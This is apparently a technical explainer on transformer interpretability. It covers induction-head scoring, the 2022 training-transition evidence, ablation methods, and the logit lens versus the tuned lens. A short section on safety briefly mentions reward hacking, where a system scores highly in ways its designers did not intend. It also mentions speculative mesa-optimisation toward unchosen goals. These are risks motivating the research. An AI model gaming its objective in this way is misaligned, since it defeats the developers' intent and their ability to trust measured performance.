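1. Generate 25 random tokens, again without the most and least common ones.
2. Pass the head's output through the unembedding to get its effect on each logit.
3. Subtract the average effect.
4. Apply a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.
5. Divide the result for the token the head attends to by the total for all the tokens in the sample.
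6. Rescale so that −1 means the head raises only other tokens and 1 means it raises only the attended one.

They average the result over ten sequences. Written as a formula, the share in step 5 is

share = ReLU(z(a) − z̄) / Σ ReLU(z(k) − z̄)

where z(k) is the head's effect on the logit of token k, z̄ is the average effect, a is the attended token, and the sum runs over the tokens in the sample. In a toy vocabulary of four tokens, a head that attends to x might have these effects:

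| Token | Effect on logit | After subtracting the average | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| x | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| y | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| z | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The share is 3/4, which becomes 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. Without the subtraction, x's share would be 6/12, and adding 10 to every logit would change it to 16/52 without changing the model's predictions.

Olsson and colleagues report that the score ranges from 0 to 0.5 before rescaling. A simple proportion would range from 0 to 1, so their exact denominator is unclear. Anyone reimplementing the score should at least check that a head that copies perfectly gets 1.

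The score is a ratio, so a head that raises only the attended token's logit, by 0.001, scores as high as one that raises it by 10. Only the unscaled attribution shows whether the head is strong enough to affect a prediction. Because the random sequence contains no repeat, the score measures whether the head copies whatever token it attends to, even if induction would predict a different one. Many heads that are not induction heads do this. Aoyama and colleagues instead compute the share on a repeated sequence and count only the correct next token, so their version measures attention to the right position and copying together. They found it so closely correlated with prefix matching that they mainly report prefix matching.

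Olsson and colleagues also acknowledge that they forgot to begin the copying sequences with a start-of-text token, as they had done for the prefix-matching sequences. Without that token, some heads that match prefixes in real text get unusually low scores, probably because they normally attend to that token when there is no match.

### Scores for the whole model

A model can contain a head with a high prefix-matching score and still fail to predict the repeated tokens, for example because other heads outweigh it. Associative recall measures the prediction itself. Aoyama and colleagues compute it in two forms over the second copy of the block:

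accuracy = (1/T) · Σ [1 if the model's top prediction for position i is correct, otherwise 0]

mean rank = (1/T) · Σ (rank of the correct token at position i)

with i again running from T+1 to 2T. Rank picks up progress that accuracy misses. As Aoyama and colleagues point out, the correct token can climb from last place, 50,257th in GPT-2's vocabulary, to second without changing the accuracy at all.

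Both formulas include the first token of the second copy, which the model has to predict before it has seen any repetition. Even perfect induction therefore gives an accuracy of only about 0.98 for T = 50. The effect on the mean rank can be much larger. If the model ranks that token no better than chance, the token's rank averages about 25,000, which adds about 500 to a mean over 50 tokens. Starting the average one position later avoids this.

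Another common measure is the loss gap L₁ − L₂, where L₁ is the average loss on the first copy and L₂ is the average loss on the second. If tokens are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,257, the lowest possible expected loss on the first copy is about 10.8 nats per token, which a model reaches by giving every token equal probability. A trained model typically does worse because it has learned to predict ordinary language, so it gives most random tokens less than an equal share of the probability. On the second copy, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7 nats per token.

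A large gap does not prove induction, however. A model that has learned only that tokens in the context tend to recur, and nothing about their order, could spread its probability evenly over the 50 tokens of the block. Its loss would be ln 50, or 3.9 nats, which gives a gap of nearly 7 nats without any prefix matching. If it also excluded tokens that had already recurred, the loss would fall to about 3.0 nats. Only losses clearly below that require the model to use the order of the block. The gap can also widen because L₁ rises as the model becomes more confident about ordinary language, so it helps to report L₂ as well.

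The in-context learning score is broader still. It measures how much the loss on ordinary text falls between an early position and a late one:

ICL = L(50) − L(500)

where L(n) is the average loss on the nth token over many texts. If the loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is 0.4. Olsson and colleagues chose these positions somewhat arbitrarily, with 500 near the end of their 512-token test texts. Their formal definition subtracts in the opposite order, so some published values are negative. The score includes every way in which a longer context helps, such as knowing the topic or the author's style, and it can't distinguish induction from the rest. Its behaviour over training is what made induction heads famous, and the next section covers it.

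### Heads that match but do not copy cleanly

Prefix matching and copying usually go together. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores too, especially among the heads that matched most strongly. The exceptions are a good reason to compute both. The paper describes three heads from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters:

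| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The literal copying head behaves as the definition suggests. Olsson and colleagues tested it on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* followed by a repeat of the first few sentences. The head predicted names such as "Dursley", the phrase "a small son" and the repeated sentences, each time by attending to where the words had appeared earlier.

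Olsson and colleagues tested the translation head on one sentence in English, French and German. As the model read a later version, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning came next. Its attention moved back and forth where the languages order their words differently. But the head didn't always directly raise the logit of the correct translation, and they guess that later layers process its output further. This would explain the low copying score, since direct attribution leaves out the effects of later layers.

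The translation head's copying score of 0.20 is 60% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top. A head that copies nothing would score near the bottom, not at zero. For example, a head that raised 25 tokens equally would have a share of only 0.04. So the translation head does copy random tokens, but less cleanly than the other two.

For the pattern-matching head, Olsson and colleagues wrote lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head should attend to an earlier line of the same type. On a range of similar problems it put about 65% of its attention in the right places. It often ignored lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to another type. (The paper puts this head at layer 8 in one place and layer 26 in another.)

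The random-token scores don't show that one of these heads translates and another sorts lines by category. *Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests this is because some heads do complicated work on natural text and fall back on induction when random tokens leave them nothing else to use. The post also gives an example from the smallest GPT-2, where four heads rank in the top 10% on both scores. In sentences where the model has to supply the right person's name, two of the four mainly pass information to later heads, and the other two are among the heads that finally copy the name.

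The scores can also miss heads that rely on distant context. In a comment under the post, its author describes an experiment on the same model that replaced the distant context with unrelated text for one head at a time and measured the increase in the model's loss. Some heads depended heavily on that context but had low induction scores, and it was unclear how they used it.

The two scores disagree most sharply in larger models. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers that had high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores, and called them anti-copying heads. Such a head attends to the token that induction would predict, then makes the model less likely to predict it. It is not an induction head by the 2022 definition, but a monitor that recorded only attention would count it as one. The ReLU also hides the size of the effect, because a head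 can score −1 whether it lowers the token's logit slightly or strongly. A mildly negative score is ambiguous too, since the head may be raising the attended token's logit while raising those of other tokens more. The signed attribution from before the ReLU resolves both problems.

### Checking the scores against the weights

Behavioural scores depend on the inputs. In a small model without MLPs, researchers can check them against the weights, which don't depend on any input. For copying, the relevant matrix is

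M = W_U W_O W_V W_E

where W_E is the embedding and W_U the unembedding. M gives the effect of attending to each token on the logit of every token. A head that copies should map tokens to themselves, so M should have mostly positive eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that M only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor. A positive eigenvalue therefore means that a combination of tokens raises its own logits.) The summary statistic is

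Σ λ / Σ |λ|

over all eigenvalues λ. It is 1 if they are all positive, and near 0 for a random matrix, which has about as many negative ones as positive. Eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 give 4/6, or 0.67.

Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. For example, in a two-token vocabulary, the matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2. It copies on average, but the −1 in the top left corner means that attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit.

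For prefix matching, the corresponding matrix is the W in the formula for the two-head circuit. Olsson and colleagues compute one such matrix for each earlier head, weight it by that head's previous-token score, add the results and take the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. A large positive trace means that the induction head attends to positions whose preceding token matches the current one.

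In the two-layer model of 2021, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues on both weight-based measures. Elhage and colleagues had first noticed these heads because the heads read so much from an earlier head, so they considered whether the result was circular. They argue that it isn't, because a strong connection could just as well have been negative. Olsson and colleagues then compared behavioural scores with the weight-based measures across their small attention-only models. They report that each score correlates well with its weight-based counterpart, but they show this in plots without giving correlation coefficients. The check doesn't extend to large models, where MLPs change the residual stream between heads and the matrix products no longer describe the whole computation.

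Other researchers reproduced parts of this work, and Olsson and colleagues published those researchers' comments with the paper. Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found candidate induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. When a paragraph was repeated, head 20 of layer 21 in the largest GPT-2 attended from almost every token in the second copy to the token after its match in the first. A search has to cover every layer because the depth of induction heads varies between models. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of their small attention-only models but mostly in the first half of their 24- and 40-layer models.

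Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported a more direct test of the mechanism. His team trained two-layer attention-only models and found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. They then replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the head's reduction in loss remained. For example, if removing a head raises the loss by 0.20 nats and using the idealised pattern raises it by 0.07, the idealised pattern preserves 65% of the reduction.

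Attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to the first token and to exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%. Also allowing two-token matches, as in A B C … A B → C, recovered a further 10%, which leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained.

A correction to the 2021 paper also suggests that these heads use longer matches. The original diagram showed the induction heads reading from a single previous-token head, but Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code that produced it. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. A repeated block of random tokens can't distinguish the two kinds of match, because in the second copy, matching the previous two tokens leads to the same position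 as matching the current token alone.

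## 2022: induction scores tracked through training

Olsson and colleagues also computed these scores on training checkpoints from 34 transformers, the first large use of an induction score as a training diagnostic. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, and over the same period the model became much better at using its context. They argue that the formation of induction heads largely caused this improvement, and that these heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. The evidence is strong for the smallest models and much weaker for large ones.

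### The models and the measurements

Most of the evidence comes from twelve small models with one to six layers, one with MLPs and one without at each depth. Each trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, and Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each, one every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens. They also studied six full-scale models, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, but had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each, mostly spaced so that the step number doubled each time. The remaining models include small ones trained on a second dataset and some with a modified architecture.

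*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* ran the model at each checkpoint on the same 10,000 texts of 512 tokens and recorded the loss on every token. The in-context learning score is computed from the average loss at each position. The paper also picked one random token from each text, the same one for every model and checkpoint. The losses on these tokens form a list of 10,000 numbers for each checkpoint, called the per-token loss vector.

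### An abrupt change early in training

Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the in-context learning score, L(50) − L(500), rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on geometric average. Before the rise, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, and afterwards it kept improving. The paper reports that over 75% of final in-context learning formed in this window. That requires a starting score below 0.1, since a rise from 0.15 to 0.4 would account for only about 63% of the final score.

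The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose abruptly in the same window. The loss also began to fall faster than it had just before, which produced a bump in the loss curve. Everywhere else in training, each further billion tokens improves the loss less than the last. Olsson and colleagues take the bump as a sign of a widespread change in behaviour, because learning a single ability such as arithmetic would barely change the average loss.

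One-layer models form no induction heads, as the argument in the previous section predicts. Their in-context learning score stays low, and their loss curves have no bump. Among the small models, the loss curves of the deeper models first separate from that of the one-layer model at the transition.

The paper gives inconsistent timings for the transition, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in its main text and 1 to 3 billion in its description of the small models. The difference affects one of the paper's controls. Olsson and colleagues say that no scheduled change in the training settings seems to explain the transition, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which is before the first window but inside the second. The one-layer models are a better control, because they trained on the same schedule and had no transition. The schedule could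 still affect when the transition comes, as could other factors. For example, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found in a simplified transformer that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

### What changed on individual tokens

The per-token loss vectors show whether a model is still improving in the same way as before, which the average loss can hide. Suppose the vector had only two entries, one for an ordinary token and one for a token that repeats an earlier phrase:

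| Checkpoint | Ordinary token | Repeated token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

The average loss falls by 1.5 nats from each checkpoint to the next, so the loss curve is a straight line. On a plot with one axis for each token's loss, the checkpoints first move mainly along the ordinary-token axis, then turn sharply toward lower loss on the repeated token.

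With 10,000 tokens there are 10,000 axes, so Olsson and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, and plotted the first two. They analysed the checkpoints of all twelve small models together, and those of the six full-scale models together, so the paths within each group share the same axes. The path of every model with more than one layer turned abruptly during the transition.

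A turn in such a plot is weak evidence on its own, because even a random walk traces smooth curves with turning points when PCA projects it onto two components. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns about this in its own plots, and treats a turn there as meaningful only because a separate loss measurement agrees with it. The turn in the 2022 plots has similar support, since it coincides with the rise in the head scores and is absent in one-layer models.

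Olsson and colleagues compared per-token losses on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* at the start and end of the transition. Most of the changes were on tokens that occur several times in the passage. The model became much better at predicting "leys", the end of "The Dursleys", which appears repeatedly. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the model now predicted that name again. An induction head would cause this error, whereas a general improvement in language modelling would not explain it. The paper presents the passage only as an illustration, and the ablations below test the same idea on all 10,000 tokens.

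Other researchers have since extended per-token analysis. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra group texts whose losses change in similar ways during training, and find breakthroughs that the average loss conceals. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) follows a million individual tokens. In its examples, each token's loss drops mostly within one limited period, and these periods are spread across training, which fits Michaud and colleagues' explanation of smooth loss curves. The examples come from tokens selected for an especially clear signal, so they don't show how common this pattern is. If the pattern is general, the 2022 transition was unusual mainly because so many tokens improved at once.

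### The case for a causal link

Two sharp changes are unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance, so they are almost certainly connected. The simplest explanation is that induction heads do the in-context learning. The most serious alternative is that both changes have a common cause. The transition might be the point where a model learns to make heads in different layers work together. Induction heads need that ability, but so do many other mechanisms that could improve predictions late in a text. In that case, induction heads would form at the same time as the improvement but cause only part of it.

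All models trained on the same dataset saw the same texts in the same order, so one stretch of data could have triggered the transition in all of them. This is unlikely, because Olsson and colleagues saw the same kind of transition in another set of small models trained only on internet books. But they trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much the timing varies between runs that differ only in their random starting weights.

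In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a two-layer attention-only model of about 3 million parameters in more detail. The model learned which token tends to follow which in the first 900 steps, then common short phrases up to step 6,500. The scores of its previous-token heads rose next. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, the scores of two induction heads rose and in-context learning improved. Runs from other random seeds went through similar stages. The link between induction heads and in-context learning is therefore less likely to be an accident of one run or data order, at least in very small models, but the two could still have a common cause.

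### Smeared keys

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning or only correlate with it, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads would form more easily. If the heads cause the improvement, a change in when they form should also change when it occurs.

An ordinary induction head needs an earlier layer only because its keys have to contain information about the preceding token. The modified models supply this information directly by mixing each key with the one before it:

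k′(j) = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j−1)

Here k(j) is the ordinary key at position j, and k′(j) is the key the head uses, which Olsson and colleagues call a smeared key. Each head has its own learned number α, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first key of a text stays the same.

In "Marie Curie met Marie", a head with σ(α) = 0.1 has a key at "Curie" that is one tenth "Curie" and nine tenths "Marie". The query from the second "Marie" can match that key, so the head attends to "Curie" without a previous-token head. With σ(α) = 1, the head is an ordinary attention head. Training sets the amount of smearing for each head.

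If induction heads are the main mechanism, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the transition, and deeper ones might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads are one of several major contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the original time. The results matched the first prediction. Unlike its unmodified control, a one-layer model with smeared keys developed in-context learning. The two-layer model developed it earlier than its control. The paper shows the size of these effects only in plots.

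The one-layer result considerably weakens the common-cause explanation. A one-layer model has no heads in different layers to combine, so the improvement can't require a general ability to combine them. Access to the preceding token was enough. The result is somewhat less conclusive about induction itself, because smeared keys let a head use any two-token pattern, including patterns that don't involve repetition.

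Olsson and colleagues describe induction heads as the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. Larger models might add other mechanisms. The smeared-key experiment offers little evidence on this point because the paper presents its results only for one- and two-layer models, although the main text mentions "two-layer and larger" models.

### Pattern-preserving ablation

The other intervention was to remove heads from trained models one at a time. The simplest version, full ablation, zeroes a head's output and lets the rest of the model run as usual, which makes the results harder to interpret when heads work in sequence. For example, when a model reads "Marie Curie met Marie" without its previous-token head, the induction head can't find "Curie" and the prediction fails. The measurement attributes the whole failure to the previous-token head, even though that head wrote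 nothing about "Curie" to the output.

Olsson and colleagues therefore relied mainly on pattern-preserving ablation, which has two steps:

1. Run the model normally and save the attention weights of every head.
2. Run it again on the same text with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force every other head to use its saved attention weights.

The removed head no longer contributes to what later heads copy, but it still influences where they attend. In the example, removing the previous-token head leaves the induction head's attention weight on "Curie" unchanged, so the induction head still raises the logit of "Curie". The method therefore attributes the prediction to the heads that write it. A small effect for a previous-token head does not mean that the circuit could have formed or worked without it.

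The method has a further advantage in attention-only models. Once the attention weights are fixed, each head is linear, so removing it subtracts from the logits exactly the terms that pass through it, apart from the rescaling by the final normalisation. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) used a stricter variant on a small model whose task was to pick the right label from its context. Removing the outputs of the first-layer heads while holding the second layer's attention weights and value vectors fixed reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. The first-layer heads therefore contributed to accuracy almost entirely through the second layer.

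Olsson and colleagues performed more than 50,000 ablations, covering the heads of the small models at every checkpoint, and summarised each in two ways, one of which was the change in the in-context learning score. In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training.

Removing most other heads raised the score, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Suppose L(50) is 3.0 nats and L(500) is 2.6, for a score of 0.4. Removing a head that helps predict common phrases might raise the losses to 3.4 and 2.8. The model is now worse at both positions, but its score has risen to 0.6 because the longer context at position 500 partly compensates for the missing head. Judging an ablation therefore requires the two losses as well as the score.

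The second summary measures whether removing a head reverses the transition. Subtracting the per-token loss vector at the start of the transition from the one at the end gives the before-and-after vector. One scales it to length 1 and takes its dot product with the change in losses that the ablation causes. With three tokens, the calculation could look like this:

| | "leys" | "Potter" | Unrelated token |
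|---|---|---|---|
| Change over the transition | −3.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Change on removing head X | +2.5 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Change on removing head Y | 0.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 |

The value for head X is about −2.6, so removing it undoes much of what the model learned in the transition. The value for head Y is 0, although the model depends on it for other things. In the real models, induction heads had negative values.

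The paper lists two exceptions as unexplained. In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that developed in the second half of training was not an induction head, but removing it also had an effect like reversing the transition. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

MLPs make ablation less reliable in general. Removing a head changes the input to every later MLP, which may disrupt neurons that did not depend on that head's information. Redundancy can also hide a head's importance, for example when an MLP uses two heads but would work with only one. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning in small attention-only models, and call the evidence for models with MLPs only suggestive.

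### How the evidence changes with model size

The full-scale models were not ablated because of the computation required. The number of heads grows roughly as N^0.33, where N is the number of parameters, and the computation for each ablation grows as N, so ablating every head takes computation proportional to about N^1.33. A model a thousand times larger therefore needs about ten thousand times as much computation for each checkpoint.

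The paper grades its own evidence. These are the grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores rise together | medium | medium | medium |
| Smeared keys | medium | medium | weak |
| Ablation | strong | medium | none |
| Overall | strong | medium | medium |

For the more modest claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, the overall grades are strong, strong and medium.

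The medium grade for large models seems generous, because it depends on the scores rising together and the checkpoints are too sparse to show this in much detail. All the full-scale models have a checkpoint at step 2,048, or 2.15 billion tokens. The four smaller ones have their next two at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion, so only one falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The two largest used more tokens per step after step 2,048 and have at most one in that window, whereas a small model has about fifty. Two changes could therefore be a billion tokens apart and still appear simultaneous, and a gradual rise could look abrupt. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that with only 15 points in time, simultaneous changes are less surprising and provide weaker evidence.

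The rest of the case for large models is by analogy with small ones. Both show the same rise in the in-context learning score, the same turn in their loss vectors and the same growth of induction heads. A different mechanism taking over at some size might be expected to cause a visible break in these measurements. But large models have many more heads, and so more room for other mechanisms that combine heads across layers. If all of these form during the same transition, those unrelated to induction could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do without changing the measurements much.

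### Why a flat score can hide change

After the transition, the in-context learning score stays at about 0.4 nats. One could easily conclude that in-context learning was complete by then and that the same heads went on providing it. The score doesn't support this, because it is a difference between two losses that both keep falling:

| | L(50) | L(500) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the transition | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
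| Much later | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

In this invented example, the later model predicts the 50th token far better, perhaps because it has learned more about the world or needs fewer words to identify the subject. To keep its lead at the 500th token, it must gain another 0.4 nats from the context beyond what that knowledge provides. This gain is probably harder to get than the first 0.4 nats, when copying a repeated name was enough. New mechanisms may now produce part of it, and induction heads less of it, without any change in the score.

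The score is also nearly the same across model sizes, from a two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. After that, their loss falls by about the same amount as a small model's. Olsson and colleagues also found only slight differences between models when they compared the last token of an 8,192-token context with various earlier ones. They could not explain why, as models grow, their increasing ability to use context should so closely balance the increasing difficulty of what remains to be predicted.

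"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" therefore presents the case that induction heads account for most in-context learning as stronger at the transition than at the end of training. In the small attention-only models, the ablations also support the case at the end of training, since their effect lasted to the final checkpoint. In large models, the transition comes only 1 to 2% of the way through training, so nearly all of training comes after the point where the argument is strongest. Later studies have challenged the idea that induction heads account for most in-context learning in finished models.

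### Why abrupt change mattered for safety

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic said they wanted to find out whether reverse-engineering neural networks could help people be confident that the networks are safe. Abrupt changes make this harder, because a dangerous ability could appear suddenly during training or with an increase in scale, leaving researchers and society little time to prepare. The paper's example is reward hacking, which can emerge abruptly and in which a system achieves a high score on its objective in a way its designers did not intend. The induction transition gave researchers a chance to study a sudden change whose internal mechanism they partly understood.

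In-context learning was itself a concern because it lets a model's behaviour change during use, without further training, which makes it harder to predict what the model will do after a long context. Some researchers had speculated that in-context learning might depend on mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model runs its own optimisation process, possibly toward goals nobody chose. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of this. At least in small models, the main mechanism appeared to be much simpler, with the model finding an earlier match and copying what followed.

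An ability narrower than induction might leave no visible trace in the average loss, so a developer would need a test designed for it in advance. How sudden a change looks also depends on the measurement. In their two-layer model, Hoogland and colleagues found that the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads began writing to and reading from the same residual-stream directions between steps 900 and 6,500. This happened before there was any measurable sign of induction in the model's outputs or attention patterns.

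## 2021–2023: where the logit lens misleads, and the tuned lens

A logit-lens reading can be wrong even when the model's prediction is right, because the lens assumes that the middle layers use the same directions as the last one. By 2023, researchers knew of several models in which this assumption failed. Belrose and colleagues responded with the tuned lens, which adds a trained map for each layer. It matches the model's output much more closely than the logit lens does, but its readings depend on the trained map as well as the model.

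### One model, two readings

In the toy model with the words "cat", "dog" and "fish", the middle layer's state was (0.2, 0.4), which decodes to probabilities of 0.37, 0.46 and 0.17. Suppose the model instead stores this state rotated by a quarter turn, as (−0.4, 0.2), and the next layer first rotates it back, which for this state means adding (0.6, 0.2). The rest of the computation is unchanged, so the model still ends at (2.0, 0.5) and predicts "cat" with a probability of 0.81.

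The lens, however, applies the unembedding to the rotated state, which gives logits of −0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 and probabilities of about 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39. Dog was narrowly the most probable and now ties with fish, although the model contains the same information and gives the same output.

An odd logit-lens reading from a middle layer can mean either that the layer has no sensible prediction yet or that it represents one in directions that the unembedding doesn't match. Training discourages the layers from all rotating the residual stream, but it does little to discourage smaller changes of direction, which can accumulate over dozens of layers.

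### Failures in real models

In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of models from EleutherAI. The proposed remedy was to keep the model's last layer and skip only the ones before it:

p_l = softmax( W_U · Norm(h(l) + F(h(l))) )

where F is the last layer's function. This helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues tried the extended lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B with a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

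The lens also did badly on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, its top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. Sharing a matrix between embedding and unembedding can't explain this alone, because GPT-2 also shares one, and there the input token stops being the top token after a single layer. A low rank for the final answer at a middle layer therefore doesn't mean the same thing in BLOOM as in GPT-2.

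Even where the lens gives plausible tokens, it can assign some vocabulary items more probability, on average, than the model's final output does. Belrose and colleagues measure this bias by averaging each item's probability over all positions in a large set of texts, once for the lens and once for the final output. The bias at layer l is the KL divergence D(final average‖lens average).

Errors on individual tokens don't count as bias if they cancel out. Suppose a model predicts cat with a probability of 0.9 on one text and dog with 0.9 on another, so that each word averages 0.5. A lens that gives both words 0.5 on both texts is uninformative but unbiased. A lens that gives cat 0.9 on both texts has a bias of about 0.74 bits. (A bit is 0.69 nats.)

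In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the tokens that the model predicts get, on geometric average, a sixteenth of the probability they should have. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, though Pythia 12B is 75 times as large.

This undermines the idea that the layers show a model revising its prediction as it takes in evidence. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a predictable direction, because anyone who knew the direction could bet against them and win. If a lens underrates commas at layer 10, that error will tend to make commas gain probability by the last layer, whatever the text is about.

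Belrose and colleagues point to two properties of the residual stream that could cause these errors. The first is that a few outlier dimensions vary far more than the rest, by amounts that differ between layers. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4. Because of the final normalisation, a huge value in one dimension shrinks every logit that depends on the others. If a later layer removes that value before the model's output, the logit lens will make the middle layers' predictions look less confident than they are.

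The second property is drift in the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. Belrose and colleagues compare two layers by the cosine similarity of their covariance matrices, which is 1 when the matrices are proportional. If the toy state's two dimensions are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1, a quarter turn swaps the variances and the similarity falls to 8/17, or about 0.47.

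After removing the two outliers from Pythia 12B, they found that the similarity between two states fell smoothly as the number of layers between them grew. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, whose format the lens assumes. This drift means that the lens passes vectors to the unembedding that are quite unlike those it received in training. The drift doesn't prove that layers rotate the stream, since they also add new information to it.

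### An offset, then a matrix

The logit lens treats the sum of all later updates as zero. The first correction replaces zero with a constant vector b_l, which training chooses separately for each layer:

p_l = softmax( W_U · Norm(h(l) + b_l) )

If the later layers of the unrotated toy model add (1.8, 0.1) on every text, the lens with b_l = (1.8, 0.1) gives the model's final prediction exactly.

An offset can't undo a rotation. The rotated state (−0.4, 0.2) needs an offset of (2.4, 0.3) to reach the final vector (2.0, 0.5). Another text might have the original state (0.5, −0.3), which becomes (0.3, 0.5) after rotation and should end at (2.3, −0.2). That requires an offset of (2.0, −0.7), and no single vector can be both. The second correction is therefore a matrix A_l that maps the layer's directions onto the final layer's:

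p_l = softmax( W_U · Norm(A_l h(l) + b_l) )

This is the tuned lens. In the toy model, A_l has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so it turns (−0.4, 0.2) back into (0.2, 0.4), and b_l is again (1.8, 0.1).

For a model with a residual stream of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,280 items, A_l has about 4 million entries, while a new unembedding for that layer would have about 103 million. Belrose and colleagues tried training new unembeddings, but this took more steps and larger batches and often gave worse predictions.

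Training leaves the model itself unchanged and minimises

D( final distribution ‖ tuned-lens distribution )

averaged over many tokens. The same vector at layer l can lead to different final distributions, for instance because later layers bring in different words from elsewhere in the text. The reading that minimises the loss is then the average of those distributions. If the toy model's later layers add (1.8, 0.1) half the time and nothing the other half, and the state gives no clue which, the best reading is 0.59 for cat, 0.32 for dog and 0.09 for fish. A logit lens estimates what the model would predict if the later layers wrote nothing, whereas a tuned lens estimates what the model will predict, given a linear view of the current vector.

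The recipe is short:

- start with A_l as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so that training begins from the logit lens;
- run 250 steps of gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, on batches of 262,144 tokens;
- start with a learning rate of 1.0, or 0.25 when keeping the model's last layer, and reduce it linearly;
- clip gradients to a norm of 1 and use a weight decay of 0.001.

That comes to about 66 million tokens, the same number as in 31 steps of Pythia's own training. Belrose and colleagues used held-out text from the model's training distribution where they could get it, and tested on a separate portion. Training a full set of maps took under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. The result also seems not to depend much on the training text or optimiser. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained a Pythia lens with a different text and optimiser, and its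 layer-by-layer scores correlated at 0.94 to 0.99 with those from the published lens.

### How closely it matches the model

Belrose and colleagues report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss (a loss of 3 nats is a perplexity of about 20). In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and its results varied less between models. In BLOOM 560M, it was better whether or not the lenses kept the last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was also far less biased. Training a map to match the output should lower both perplexity and bias, so these improvements are weak evidence that the tuned lens's readings describe the middle layers better.

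The transfer tests are more informative about why the logit lens fails. Belrose and colleagues applied the map for one layer of Pythia 12B at another layer and measured how much the loss rose. The increase was small for neighbouring layers. Across all pairs, it had a rank correlation of −0.78 with covariance similarity, so maps tended to transfer worse between layers with less similar covariances. Transfer from layers with the outlier dimensions to layers without them was worse than the reverse. These results fit the explanation that the logit lens fails because the layers use different formats.

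Tuned lenses trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, when used with Vicuna's own unembedding. On general text, their KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of lenses trained on Vicuna, and on chat data there was no significant difference.

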